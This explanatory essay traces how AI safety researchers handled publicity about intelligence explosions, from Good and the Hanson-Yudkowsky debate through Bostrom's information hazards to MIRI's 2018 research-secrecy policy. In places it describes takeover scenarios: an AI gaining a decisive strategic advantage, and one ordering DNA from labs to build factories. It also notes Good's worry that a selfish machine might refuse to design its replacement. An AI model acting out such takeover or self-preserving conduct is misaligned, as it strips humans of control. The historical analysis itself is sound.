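# How AI safety researchers moved from withholding ideas to publishing scenarios of recursive self-improvement

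## What an intelligence explosion is, and how discussing one could do harm

An intelligence explosion is a hypothetical rapid and accelerating rise in the capability of artificial intelligence (AI), driven by AI systems that help to build better AI systems. The mathematician I. J. Good named the idea in 1965. Many of the people who have studied it since think it would be dangerous, but describing the danger also means describing how much power the process might give to whoever starts it. A government or company that hears the warning might hold back, or it might hurry to gain that power.

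### The feedback loop

AI research happens mostly at a computer. Somebody thinks of a cheaper way to train a system, writes the code, runs an experiment and reads the results. An AI system that can do some of this work speeds up the research, which produces a better system sooner, and that system can take over more of the work. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) concentrate on software, because a company can use a better model in its own research almost at once but has to wait for factories to produce better chips. The leading companies employ thousands of researchers. Chan, Winter and colleagues estimate that a single leading developer already has enough computing power to run the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers, if AI systems reach expert level at about today's running costs.

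Whether this adds up to an explosion depends on how fast the research gets harder. Suppose a team takes a year to build a system that doubles the speed of research. The next improvement of the same size takes six months, the one after that three, and the following one six weeks. But if each improvement is also twice as hard to find as the last, the extra speed only just keeps up, every step goes on taking a year, and nothing explodes. (Economists have an equation for this contest, and much of the technical argument since 2023 concerns one number in it.)

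Chan and colleagues discuss other limits. Experiments need computing power and training needs data, and adding researchers does not automatically provide more of either. Some tasks may resist automation and hold up everything else. Some steps also take time, such as training runs, which can last three months or more. Chan and colleagues think the loop could overcome all these limits, though they call the evidence preliminary and mixed. A rough calculation by Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, suggests that the feedback is still too weak to sustain an acceleration by itself, though it seems to be getting stronger.

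*Recursive self-improvement* usually means AI systems improving AI systems, so that each gain helps produce the next, but usage varies. Cunningham and colleagues note that some people apply the term to any technology that contributes to its own improvement, and others only to a technology that has fully automated its own improvement. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026) deliberately defines it broadly to include cases where humans still do almost all of the work and cases where the gains soon taper off. By that definition, a company can be doing recursive self-improvement today with no sign of an intelligence explosion.

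"Intelligence explosion" also has no single definition. Chan and colleagues use it to mean years of progress compressed into months or less. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) describes it in its glossary in terms of exponential growth, while Cunningham and colleagues reserve the term for capabilities that go to infinity in finite time. Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects a literal infinity; the mathematics describes the steep part of the curve.

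Automation of AI research and development (*AI R&D automation*) means AI systems doing the research and engineering that produce better AI systems. It can be partial, and some of it has already happened. Chan and colleagues cite Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, which reports that AI wrote over 80% of its approved code in May 2026, up from low single digits in January 2025. AI completed 26% of its R&D work with only high-level human supervision in August 2026, up from 1% in March. These figures are self-reported, and writing most of the code does not amount to doing most of the research.

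*Timelines* are estimates of when a given level of AI will arrive. *Takeoff* is the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level to far beyond it. *AI Takeoff*, an entry on LessWrong, the discussion site where much of this debate has taken place, describes the end point as AI that can "control the fate of civilization". As *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff* recounts, the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined the speed of takeoff by its duration in his book *Superintelligence*, with a slow takeoff lasting decades or centuries and a fast one lasting minutes to days. Tom Davidson, writing for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy in 2023, used an earlier starting point. He asked how long it would take to get from AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by economic value, to AI that could automate all of them. He started there because he thought the more important disagreement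 was about AI that is still below human level but already has huge effects.

Timelines (when human-level AI will arrive) and takeoff (how quickly it will then improve) are separate questions. One person may expect human-level AI in 2060 and something vastly superior a week later, while another expects it in 2028, followed by a decade of gradual progress. The takeoff forecast is probably the more delicate one to discuss in public, because predicting a fast takeoff alerts people to the danger but also to what they could gain by getting there first. If takeoff is fast, a rival a few months behind may be far less capable, which is why Ord thinks recursive self-improvement makes a winner-take-all outcome more likely. Chan and colleagues add that a state might turn a modest military lead into a decisive one, and that this prospect could push its rivals to act first.

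### Bostrom's information hazards

The standard vocabulary for this worry comes from Bostrom's *Information Hazards* (2011), which defines an information hazard as a risk from the spread, or possible spread, of true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. The research group Convergence Analysis stresses in a guide to the concept that a paper on a plausibly dangerous technology can be an information hazard even if the technology turns out to be safe, because the term refers to a risk. Where nobody has a specific reason to suspect a risk, the group prefers "potential information hazard", since otherwise the label would apply to all of biology.

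Bostrom's definition of an information hazard covers only true information, and nobody yet knows whether an intelligence explosion is possible, so it is unclear whether forecasts of one qualify. If an intelligence explosion is impossible, a warning about it is not an information hazard by his definition, but the warning could still lead people to race to create one.

Bostrom sorts the hazards partly by what passes from one person to another. A data hazard comes from specific details, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen. An idea hazard comes from a general idea, even without the details. A well-prepared developer may need only the idea of using fission to make a bomb, and sometimes the news that somebody has succeeded is help enough. An attention hazard arises when someone draws attention to a potent idea, even one already in print. For instance, talking mainly about defence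 against viruses may suggest to an enemy that viruses are the weapon to look into. A template hazard comes from an example that others copy, such as a bad role model. An evocation hazard comes from the way something is described, as when a vivid description of an event triggers mental processes that a dry account would not.

He also describes a signalling hazard, which discourages discussion. Some topics attract cranks, so serious academics avoid them to protect their reputations, and important areas go unstudied.

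Bostrom catalogued these harms but expressly did not try to work out how common or serious they are, or how they compare with the benefits of information. Nobody can therefore decide whether to publish something just by identifying where it fits in his list.

The attention hazard causes the most trouble for people who warn about AI, because it can arise without anyone revealing a secret. Bostrom describes an actor who wants to do harm and has countless ways to do it. Investigating any one of them takes time and money, so most go unexamined, including many that could be found in a library. If a well-informed person then warns the public about one of them, the actor may learn nothing new about how it works, but does learn that someone who has thought hard about the matter ranks it among the most potent, and moves it to the top of the list. Bostrom adds that the better defenders get at identifying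 their own worst vulnerabilities, the more useful their conclusions are to an attacker.

At least one group has admitted that public warnings drew its attention to a weapon. In April 1999, a month before al-Qa'ida began its anthrax programme, Ayman al-Zawahiri wrote to the head of its military committee that the group became aware of biological weapons only when "the enemy drew our attention to them by repeatedly expressing concerns" about how easy they were to make. René Pita and Rohan Gunaratna, who quote the message in the Combating Terrorism Center's *Revisiting al-Qa'ida's Anthrax Program*, think he may have been referring to William Cohen, the US defence secretary. In 1997 Cohen held up a five-pound bag of sugar on television and said that the same amount of anthrax could kill half of Washington.

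This is unusually good evidence, as al-Zawahiri was writing privately to a colleague and had no obvious reason to flatter American officials. But it is a single case, and George Tenet, the former CIA director, instead traced the group's interest to the Aum Shinrikyo cult's nerve-gas attack on the Tokyo subway in 1995. Even if warnings did prompt al-Qa'ida's attempt, they did not supply the means to succeed. The budget was $2,000 to $4,000, and the first microbiologist the group recruited never obtained a pathogenic strain.

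*Information Hazards in Biotechnology* (Lewis, Millett and colleagues, 2018) gives a stranger example. When Western powers publicly renounced biological weapons in the Geneva protocols, Japan concluded that those powers thought the weapons useful and started developing its own.

With AI, the people most likely to act on talk of an intelligence explosion are companies and governments that want the medicines, profits or security it could bring, and that may sincerely believe they would be more careful than their competitors. Bostrom's category for this is the development hazard, in which progress in a field creates new capabilities that cause harm, whether or not an enemy is involved. A publication's *attention cost* is the harm it does by leading more people to pursue self-improving AI, or to pursue it sooner.

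### Old news and clumsy secrets

The idea of an intelligence explosion has been in print since 1965, but Bostrom argues that discussing an idea can do further harm even after it is public, because more discussion "can create or aggravate an attention hazard by increasing the idea's salience". People treat the amount of discussion an idea gets as a sign of its merit.

He seems right, but his point is only that further harm is possible. How much harm depends on who is listening. Lewis and colleagues argue that people can share an easily discovered hazard widely if the worrying actors are few and highly sophisticated, because those actors probably know it already or will soon work it out. If the actors are numerous and unsophisticated, publicising even an easy discovery is risky, because many of them would never have made it alone. So "everyone already knows" is a factual claim about a particular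 audience, and it could be true of a few AI laboratories but false of investors or defence ministries.

But Bostrom also warns in the same passage that clumsy attempts to suppress an idea often backfire, because an adversary who notices them may infer that the idea is valuable. His example is *Spycatcher*, a rather dull book by Peter Wright that became a bestseller after Margaret Thatcher tried to ban it. Lewis and colleagues make a similar point about late attempts at secrecy, noting that a public row over whether a result should have been published also publicizes the result.

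Secrecy can also hurt the defenders. In 2013 the discoverers of what looked like a new type of botulinum toxin withheld its genetic sequence because they believed no antitoxin worked against it. As a result, fewer groups could work on a treatment. When other laboratories obtained the bacterium, their results contradicted the finding about antitoxins, so the restriction had probably delayed the correction of a false alarm. With AI, the worry is that secrecy would leave governments unprepared for an intelligence explosion. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* lists raising awareness as a useful preparation, so that decision-makers need less time to catch up at the crucial moments.

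These points favour deciding early whether to withhold an idea. Quietly not publishing it may work while few people have thought of it, but trying to suppress it once it is circulating probably won't, and may be worse than leaving it alone.

### Three things a researcher might keep back

AI safety researchers study how to keep advanced AI from causing catastrophe. When they say they are careful about what they publish, they could be referring to technical insights, views on timelines or strategy, or vivid scenarios.

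A technical insight helps a reader build a system, for example by showing how to train a model with less computing power. Bostrom would class it as data or an idea. Safety research produces many such insights, because making AI safe overlaps with making it capable. Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on Existential Risk from Artificial Superintelligence*, says that most concrete work on alignment, meaning work on getting AI systems to behave as people intend, is capabilities work. The techniques that stopped ChatGPT from saying terrible things also made it attractive to customers and investors. Lewis and colleagues suggest that a piece of a puzzle is most hazardous when it is the hardest piece to discover, a test from biology that seems to apply to AI as well. A researcher who has such a piece can keep it from others, at least until someone rediscovers it.

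A view on timelines or strategy poses a different risk, because it can change a company's budget but nobody can build anything from it. An executive may spend very differently after hearing from someone credible that human-level AI is five years away rather than forty, or that the first company to automate its own research will leave the rest behind. This is an attention hazard, and its size depends a good deal on the speaker's standing. It is also harder to contain, because executives can form such views without help from safety researchers.

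People also hold forecasts back for reasons other than information hazards. When Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy posted her *Draft report on AI timelines*, she asked readers not to spread its key graphics on social media because the numbers might contain errors and did not represent her employer's view. A commenter on the forum post *Enough about AI timelines* objected to using timelines to persuade people, arguing that they cause panic and invite quibbling. Silence about a forecast is therefore weak evidence that the forecaster thought it dangerous.

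The vivid scenario describes, step by step, what a company does, what its AI does next, and how events run out of control. Nielsen sees a paradox here. The most convincing way to argue that AI could cause human extinction is to describe a detailed path to it, but the better the detail, the closer the description comes to a recipe. Instructions for a cheap antimatter bomb would prove that such bombs are a danger, but would also help people build them. He sympathises with an AI investor who complained that the doomers never explain convincingly how things will go wrong, but he still thinks the vagueness is "something to celebrate and preserve".

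The recipe problem looks milder for an intelligence explosion, because a story in which an AI system takes over a company's research does not contain a method for building the system. The remaining hazards are the ones Bostrom thought people overlook. The story draws attention to the idea, it may give an ambitious company a sequence of steps to copy, and it lets readers picture themselves winning, which a table of probabilities does not. But Nielsen also observes that a strong enough argument that a catastrophe is coming tends to change what people do and so avert it. The same vividness might tempt one reader and frighten another into restraint, so an author cannot make the story less tempting without also making it less frightening.

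Real documents mix these kinds. The paper by Chan and colleagues is mostly a strategic argument for governments, but it also describes what might slow the loop down, and someone who wanted the loop to run faster could use that description as a list of things to fix.

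## 1965 to 2015: the mechanism is argued over in the open

### From a lizard to an explosion

Several people contributed to the idea of the feedback loop, and Good discussed it openly. *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012) traces the idea through decades of lectures, papers and novels. In 1949 John von Neumann told an audience at the University of Illinois that above a certain critical size an automaton could build others "more complex and of higher potentialities than itself", and that the process could become explosive. In 1951 Alan Turing predicted that thinking machines would soon outstrip people, and said we should expect them to take control at some stage. Good, who had worked with Turing, combined these ideas in 1959. He predicted that once a machine was good enough, people could set it to designing a better one, and that the resulting "explosion" would end in Utopia or the extermination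 of the human race.

In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, Good (1962) describes how a machine could come to design a better one. Evolution took billions of years to produce the human baby, but only about a million of those years to develop the human form. Good inferred that the hard part would be building a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. He expected a machine matching a human baby to cost many times more, and one matching the baby Newton only a small percentage more again. People could then teach the machine how it worked and ask it to design a larger and more economical one. Since a selfish machine might refuse to design its own replacement, Good suggested letting it enlarge itself instead. He guessed that all this would happen in 1978. He wanted there to be only one such machine in the end, under the control of the United Nations, because several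 might come into conflict.

*Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) contains the famous version of the argument. It defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any human. Designing machines is one of those activities, so Good argued that such a machine could design better machines and that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow. He concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it.

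Good's "unquestionably" is too strong, because his premises imply that the machine could design a better machine than people could, but not that the gains would continue. In 2012 the philosopher David Chalmers called the missing premise the proportionality thesis. It holds that, among systems of a certain class, a given increase in intelligence produces an equal increase in the intelligence of the systems they can design. Most of the later argument about the mechanism is over whether something like this thesis is true, and over what range.

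Good wanted people to pay attention. He had already presented the material in two talks, one at a neuropsychiatric institute in October 1962 and another to engineers in January 1963, according to his own note, quoted in flyingpenguin's *Good 1964*. The paper opens by arguing for building an ultraintelligent machine early, claiming that the survival of man depends on it. By 1970 he was more concerned about safeguards and hoped people would discuss them thoroughly by 1980. He called this "my main reason for airing the matter" and proposed an association to consider it.

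The argument that there would be a race was in print almost as early. Muehlhauser quotes Cade, who argued in 1966 that a nation led by a superior, unemotional intelligence would quickly dominate the world, and that this alone guaranteed that somebody would try to build one. Good later came to a similar view. According to James Barrat's book *Our Final Invention* (2013), he wrote in 1998 that "survival" in his opening sentence should perhaps read "extinction", because international competition would prevent anyone from stopping the machines.

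The novelist and mathematician Vernor Vinge gave the idea a wider audience in 1993 with *The Coming Technological Singularity*. He thought Good had captured the essence of runaway self-improvement but had not pursued its most disturbing consequences. Vinge argued that such a machine would not be humankind's tool, any more than humans are the tools of rabbits.

### One project or the whole economy

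Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught AI theorist, wanted to start the intelligence explosion himself. In 2000 he co-founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, which became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013. Timelines' *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute* quotes its original mission from its tax filings: "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence". "Friendly" was Yudkowsky's term for an AI with goals that are good for people. The institute needed publicity to recruit staff. In 2003 Yudkowsky told a mailing list that it needed extremely bright programmers, and that he hoped to write a book on rationality that would attract them.

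In late 2008 Yudkowsky debated the intelligence explosion with Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, in a long series of blog posts. They debated it again in person in 2011. MIRI published the whole exchange in 2013 as a free e-book of some 730 pages, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*. "Foom" was the participants' word for a sudden leap in an AI's abilities.

Hanson took machine intelligence seriously, and expected engineers to copy human brains into software and run the copies cheaply. The world economy might then double every month to every year, instead of every couple of decades. The disagreement was over where the growth would happen. Hanson thought that ability comes from many separate tools and pieces of knowledge, that no team invents more than a small part of them, and that teams copy, buy and sell one another's work. A project that improved its own AI would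 still depend on the rest of the world for most of its progress, so everyone would speed up more or less together.

Yudkowsky thought that a few deep insights into how minds work could matter more than all that trade. He argued that human brains are not so different from chimpanzee brains, yet only humans went to the moon. He thought an AI able to rewrite its own methods could use each gain to find the next without waiting for anyone, and might go from unremarkable to unstoppable in weeks or even hours.

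The debate was about forecasting, but it also bears on the effects of publicity. An ambitious reader who expects Yudkowsky's sudden, local explosion has far more reason to hurry than one who expects Hanson's shared growth, and MIRI spent the next several years promoting Yudkowsky's version.

Outsiders could follow all of this for free, and some did. In a 2013 post on Econlib, the economist Bryan Caplan sided with Hanson if superintelligence came at all, but was surprised that Hanson found it plausible. He argued that although we can imagine someone clever enough to make himself cleverer, and so on without end, observation is a better guide to the world than imagination.

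### Returns on thinking

In 2012, Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon, both then at the Singularity Institute, tried to make the case respectable with a chapter written for an academic volume, "Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import." The chapter argues that there is a substantial chance of human-level AI before 2100, and that if it arrives, vastly superhuman AI will quite probably follow through an intelligence explosion. It also argues that this explosion could destroy everything people value unless it is controlled, in which case it would benefit them enormously.

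For its middle claim, *Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import* lists the advantages a digital mind would have over a human brain. A digital mind could run on more hardware and at higher speeds, edit its own code, and copy itself onto as many computers as were available. A human expert takes decades to train, but a copy of an expert AI would be an expert immediately. The chapter also argues that political and private actors who realised AI was within reach would see large advantages in building it first, and might start an arms race. The chapter itself could have helped them realise that AI was within reach, but Muehlhauser, who wrote it with Salamon, still posted a draft on LessWrong and invited comments.

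The argument still lacked a way to tell whether each gain would be big enough to make the next one possible. Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, calls this the problem of returns on cognitive reinvestment. If an AI uses some of its thinking to improve its own ability to think, how much more thinking can it then do, and if it reinvests that too, does the process die out or grow?

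He borrows a number from nuclear physics, *k*, the average number of new neutrons produced by each neutron in a reactor. The reaction grows if *k* is above one and fades if it is below. In December 1942 Enrico Fermi's first reactor in Chicago reached a *k* of 1.0006 and doubled its output every two minutes. It grew that slowly only because about 0.6% of the neutrons came late, from the breakdown of fission products. If the immediate neutrons alone had brought *k* to 1.0006, the output would have doubled every tenth of a second. Fermi knew about the late neutrons, so he could shut the reactor down in time. Someone who had only watched the output curve and kept adding uranium would have had no warning of the faster growth.

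Yudkowsky says that he intends no argument by analogy, since uranium is not intelligent, but he uses *k* to sort the positions people held:

- With *k* below one, there is an "intelligence fizzle". In many computing problems, performance rises only with the logarithm of the effort. Put in a million units of work and (using base-ten logarithms) you get 6 units back. Reinvest those 6 and the return rises by less than three millionths of a unit.
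- With *k* slightly above one, there is an "intelligence combustion". AI adds to the economy's brainpower gradually, and growth speeds up while people still have some chance to react. Yudkowsky attributes roughly this view to Hanson, but notes that Hanson had not confirmed it as fair.
- With *k* well above one and quick returns, there is an intelligence explosion. The AI improves its own software, or buys or steals more computers, without waiting for anyone to build a chip factory.

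Yudkowsky favoured the intelligence explosion hypothesis, mainly because of human evolution. Getting from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* did not take ten times as long as getting from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, so larger gains in intelligence do not seem to have needed exponentially more effort. (He calls this summary "incredibly oversimplified".) When humans invented farming, science and computers, they also could not use them to make their brains bigger or faster, whereas an AI could. This is suggestive, but natural selection and software engineering are very different, and evidence about one may have little bearing on the other. Yudkowsky knew that the case was informal. He wanted someone to write each position down as a set of growth curves and check which of them were inconsistent with history. He thought this would take about as much work as a doctoral thesis.

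He did not expect the exercise to produce a date. His median estimate for an intelligence explosion differed from his colleague Carl Shulman's by forty-five years, and he summarized the state of knowledge as "I don't know which decade and you don't know either!"

The report contains a vivid scenario in which an AI works out how proteins fold, emails DNA sequences to laboratories that make molecules to order, and uses the products to build tiny factories and then faster processors. Yudkowsky says he is wary of such stories because each one brings in many extra assumptions. His worry is about accuracy, and in an earlier paper the Singularity Institute had likewise professed an interest in "rational analyses of AI risks, not storytelling".

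MIRI set up a private mailing list for this research and promised to send its own work there first. Although this looks in hindsight like a step towards the secrecy MIRI adopted in 2018, Yudkowsky said the list was meant to foster high-quality research. He asked for researchers who could write up their results, because MIRI cared "significantly about making results accessible to the general public". In a footnote, he said he still intended to build a Friendly AI that would undergo a local intelligence explosion.

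Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) proposed that a system's intelligence rises at a rate equal to the effort going into improving it, which he calls optimization power, divided by its resistance to improvement, which he calls recalcitrance. At first people supply nearly all the effort. After a point Bostrom calls the crossover, the system supplies most of it, so the effort grows as the system improves. If recalcitrance then stays constant, growth is exponential. If it falls, growth is faster still, and if it rises quickly enough, the intelligence explosion never happens. Bostrom thought a fast or moderate takeoff was more likely than a slow one, and argued that the leading project might then gain a "decisive strategic advantage", a lead big enough to let it dominate the world.

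Bostrom had described the attention hazard in print three years earlier, so he knew better than most people that a warning can attract the wrong audience. In 2013 he, Stuart Armstrong and Shulman also published a mathematical model of an AI race in which teams cut corners on safety to finish first. Extra teams can increase the danger, and the danger also grows when teams know more about one another's capabilities. The model deals with information about who is ahead, so it is not a direct argument against publishing a book on why AI might be dangerous. But if such a book persuaded another team to enter the race, the model implies that the danger could increase.

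*Automating AI Research Poses Novel Risks* (Lermen, 2026) still cites Good's paper, the 2012 chapter and Yudkowsky's report as the conceptual background to today's forecasts.

### Did the warnings help to start the laboratories?

DeepMind and OpenAI both set out to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do any intellectual task a person can. Critics of the safety movement, and some people within it, say its warnings helped create both companies. If they are right, this would be the largest recorded harm from drawing attention to an idea.

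Cade Metz reported in the *New York Times* in 2021 that Yudkowsky introduced Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg to the investor Peter Thiel at Thiel's townhouse in 2010, and that the two created DeepMind that autumn with money from Thiel's firm. Thiel, a co-founder of PayPal, had earlier supported the Singularity Institute. According to Timelines, he matched up to $100,000 of donations to it in the winter of 2005 to 2006 and joined its board of advisors in February 2006. The institute held the first Singularity Summit, a public conference that became annual, in May 2006. Hassabis and Legg both spoke at the one in San Francisco in August 2010.

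The institute's network helped DeepMind get money, but it did not give the founders their ambition. Legg had finished a doctoral thesis called *Machine Super Intelligence* in 2008. In *Genius Makers*, Metz's book on the AI industry, Hassabis and Legg go to the Summit to reach Thiel because they need a backer unconventional enough to fund AGI. Thiel's own motives are harder to establish. For more than four years, he had been supporting an institute devoted to self-improving AI. That probably had something to do with his interest, but the meeting alone cannot prove it.

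The fund of Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who also matched donations to the institute, invested in DeepMind's second and third rounds and ended up with about 1% of the company. Tallinn is sometimes named as one of DeepMind's original backers, but he has corrected this, as his fund took no part in the first round.

For OpenAI, which launched in December 2015, the claimed influence is Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. Elon Musk, one of OpenAI's founders, recommended it on Twitter in August 2014 and called AI "potentially more dangerous than nukes". Sam Altman, another founder, wrote in a blog post in February 2015 that the book was the best thing he had seen on the subject. So both men had read the argument and taken it seriously before they started the company. But Musk was worried before the book came out. In June 2014 he told CNBC that he had invested in AI companies, including DeepMind,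 to keep an eye on the technology rather than to make money. The book may have strengthened his fear or given him a respectable authority to cite for it, but we can't tell which from his tweet.

Altman's reasoning is better documented in an email he sent to Musk in May 2015, which became public through their later litigation. He had been wondering whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI, and thought the answer was "almost definitely not". In that case, he wrote, it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". Google had bought DeepMind the year before. The email does not mention Bostrom, but an attention hazard would produce this kind of reasoning.

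On February 3, 2023, Altman wrote that Yudkowsky had "done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else" (post reproduced in the newsletter Smoking Robot, 2023). He said Yudkowsky had interested "many of us" in AGI, had helped DeepMind get funding when AGI was far outside respectable opinion, and had been critical in the decision to start OpenAI. He added that Yudkowsky might one day deserve the Nobel Peace Prize for this.

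Altman was there when OpenAI began, so his word on the decision to start it deserves weight, though he does not explain how Yudkowsky influenced it. He was not a founder of DeepMind, and on its funding he is repeating a story that others tell. "More than anyone else" is hard to take literally, given how much the researchers who made neural networks work had contributed. Altman also had a motive to credit Yudkowsky, who had been publicly accusing people like him of endangering everyone, because it is convenient to tell such a critic that he started it. *Open AI Dangerous Technology* (2023), a press article reposted without a byline, suggests that Altman may have been trolling. It also reports that Yudkowsky cried alone late at night after OpenAI's creation. Altman's remark is decent evidence that one founder of OpenAI had absorbed Yudkowsky's ideas, but poor evidence of how much difference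 they made.

The history of the idea of an intelligence explosion gives some support to the view that somebody would have founded these laboratories anyway. Von Neumann, Turing and Good all arrived at the idea or near it long before there was a safety movement, and Muehlhauser compiled his timeline partly because it might help people judge how often others reach such conclusions independently. Progress in neural networks and the investment that followed did not depend on the movement either, or require anyone to have read about an intelligence explosion. A neural network won a major image-recognition contest by a wide margin in 2012. Google bought the winning team's company the next year, and Facebook opened its own AI laboratory that December.

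This seems right about large AI laboratories in general but less convincing about DeepMind and OpenAI. DeepMind raised its first money before the 2012 breakthrough, when, by Altman's account, few respectable people would discuss AGI at all. If Thiel had not invested, Hassabis and Legg might have found another investor within months, or had to wait until neural networks became fashionable. A delay at DeepMind could also have delayed OpenAI, since Altman wanted a competitor to Google, and Google looked so far ahead in large part because it had bought DeepMind. If the warnings brought the two laboratories forward by two or three years, the attention they drew would still have done harm, even if both were bound to appear eventually.

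The same contacts may also have done some good. Legg told a LessWrong interviewer in 2011 that AI was his number one risk for the century, and according to press reports in 2014, DeepMind's founders insisted on an ethics board as a condition of the sale to Google. If the warnings had never reached anyone with money, the first well-funded AGI company might have started later, but its founders might have thought the worry was silly.

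## 2018 to 2022: research withheld by default and forecasts kept among colleagues

By 2018 MIRI needed publicity less than it had when Yudkowsky was looking for programmers. Many other people now did outreach, its finances had improved, and the speed of progress in machine learning had begun to alarm many of its staff. On 22 November it announced that it would keep most of its research private.

### Most results stay inside

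Nate Soares (2018), then MIRI's executive director, announced the policy in a blog post written with several colleagues. Under the policy, which he called "nondisclosed-by-default", most results would stay inside MIRI unless somebody explicitly decided to release them, usually because they expected a particular benefit to safety.

Soares was thinking mainly of a new line of work based on ideas from him, Yudkowsky and their colleague Benya Fallenstein. Engineers train neural networks by gradient descent, making a vast number of small corrections until the network performs well, but nobody understands much about how the resulting networks work. MIRI wanted to find a different foundation that would produce systems people could understand and direct from the start. Soares said its researchers wrote a lot of their code in the programming language Haskell and would not release the technical details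 anytime soon.

The policy covered research results and left MIRI staff free to talk about takeoff. Soares discussed related matters in the announcement itself. He called AGI a likely cause of existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or something comparably bad, and said that many of his colleagues thought short timelines at least plausible. He recalled that conversations about the singularity in 1998 tended to go in circles, and was pleased that a 14-year-old could now skip them by reading Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. He also said he had solved the original version of the "tiling agents" problem, which is roughly how an AI system could justify trusting a successor that it builds. A paper would be out "soon. Or, at least, eventually," so MIRI still meant to publish at least one technical result that bears on self-improvement.

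Soares gave five reasons for the policy:

- MIRI was in a hurry to reduce existential risk.
- Its half-confused early thoughts would not be much use to a wider set of people.
- Its researchers would get the important insights faster if they did not have to write for a wide audience or justify their intuitions to it.
- Their insights might help others build more capable AI, and they thought more freely when they did not have to worry about this.
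- Even when such a worry turned out to be silly, it helped to share the idea with colleagues first and assess the danger only before releasing it more widely.

Only the last two reasons concern danger. The others could apply to a team working on something harmless, and Soares compared MIRI to start-ups that find it easier to concentrate in "stealth mode". People who cite the policy as proof that MIRI feared its own ideas leave out more than half of the reasons for it.

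Soares used the history of electromagnetism to support the claim that early work is not worth sharing. Michael Faraday recorded his discoveries in hundreds of pages of laboratory notes and diagrams, and James Clerk Maxwell later condensed them into a few equations. Most scientists lost little by skipping the notes and waiting for the equations, but Maxwell, as Soares says himself, found those equations by reading Faraday's work. If Faraday had kept his journals internal, Maxwell could have read them only if Faraday had hired him.

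The claim about thinking freely came from experience. Soares reported that he and other researchers flinched away from ideas when they hadn't checked where those ideas might lead, and they usually hadn't because checking takes effort. MIRI tried holding retreats where everyone knew that nothing would be shared outside the group, and researchers said their brainstorming went further. These impressions come from a small group who already favoured the change, but the effect is plausible. Soares argued that people who may only have ideas that are certainly safe to publish must ignore the much larger set that are probably safe.

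### Square roots and cat pictures

MIRI called its research "deconfusion", by which Soares meant becoming able to think about a topic "without continuously accidentally spouting nonsense". At ten, he wondered how eight plus infinity could still be infinity, and what would happen if you subtracted infinity from both sides. The best mathematicians of 1700 could not have told him, but by twenty he had learned the concepts that later mathematicians worked out, and the question no longer puzzled him. He thought researchers who talk about "aiming" an AI system at a goal are in about the same position as the mathematicians of 1700.

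If researchers learn more about how to aim an AI system, they may also learn more about how to build one. Soares used two examples from mathematics to explain when this would matter.

One possibility is that insights about alignment are like interval arithmetic. A computer normally takes the square root of 4 and returns 2. In interval arithmetic, it takes a lower and an upper bound, say 3.9 and 4.1, and returns bounds on the answer, about 1.97 and 2.03. Doing this properly requires careful thought about rounding errors, but it guarantees that the error is no larger than you supposed. It doesn't make the computer any faster, so someone who discovers interval arithmetic can publish it without any risk of speeding up other people's calculations. If insights about alignment are like this, MIRI should spread them as widely as possible so that the people building powerful AI will use them.

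Insights about alignment might instead be like probability theory. Probability theory alone is not enough to recognise a cat in a photograph, and a programmer can build a program that does so without thinking much about probability. But the researchers who developed machine learning relied heavily on probability and statistics, and their successors still think about their algorithms in those terms. The people who first worked out the odds in dice games could not have foreseen this. If alignment insights are similar, publishing them might eventually make AI more powerful as well as safer, so it is much less clear that MIRI should publish them.

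Soares could not say which example was the better guide. He thought it might take five or ten years to find out what follows from a given insight, and concluded that MIRI should be ready to delay releasing its results, possibly for a very long time. Whether such a delay is reasonable depends largely on how soon someone needs the idea. It would be a mistake to withhold interval arithmetic, for example, if someone were about to launch a rocket relying on ordinary arithmetic.

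Soares conceded that if deep learning, the training of large neural networks, was already on the brink of AGI, a new theory of alignment would have no time to change how people built AI. It could do good only by being applied directly to existing systems, and there would be less danger of it helping developers reach AGI. He still kept to the policy of withholding research by default because MIRI's staff disagreed about how soon AGI would arrive, and he did not want to commit to a plan that was safe only if AGI was near.

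The case for withholding technical research therefore gets weaker as the people withholding it come to expect AGI sooner, which is worth remembering when MIRI turns to public warnings a few years later. (The concession does not extend to attention hazards. A warning that persuades a government to hurry could do harm right up to the end.)

### Five costs and an exception

Soares expected the policy to have serious drawbacks. MIRI would find it harder to attract and evaluate new researchers, since it would have fewer chances to try working with people. Researchers elsewhere would make slower progress without MIRI's insights, and would offer it less criticism and fewer ideas in return. Donors would have less evidence for judging whether the work deserved funding. Secrecy would also be socially and practically inconvenient. Soares planned to work hard at recruitment and was not very worried about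 slowing down other researchers, but he expected the remaining drawbacks to apply in full. These drawbacks were why MIRI had not adopted the policy years earlier, when it depended more on outreach and had less money.

Axios' *Breaking with tradition, AI research group goes radio silent* called the policy the most extreme reaction yet to worries about publishing potentially dangerous work. AI researchers routinely post their papers publicly online before peer review. Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, told Axios the attempt was useful, if only because it would generate data about the consequences. OpenAI had its own interest in those data, since it had already said in its charter that it expected safety and security concerns to reduce its publishing in future.

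Clark's experiment could not produce very good data, because outsiders cannot inspect unreleased results. They cannot tell whether MIRI was withholding an advance comparable to interval arithmetic, one comparable to probability theory, or little of value.

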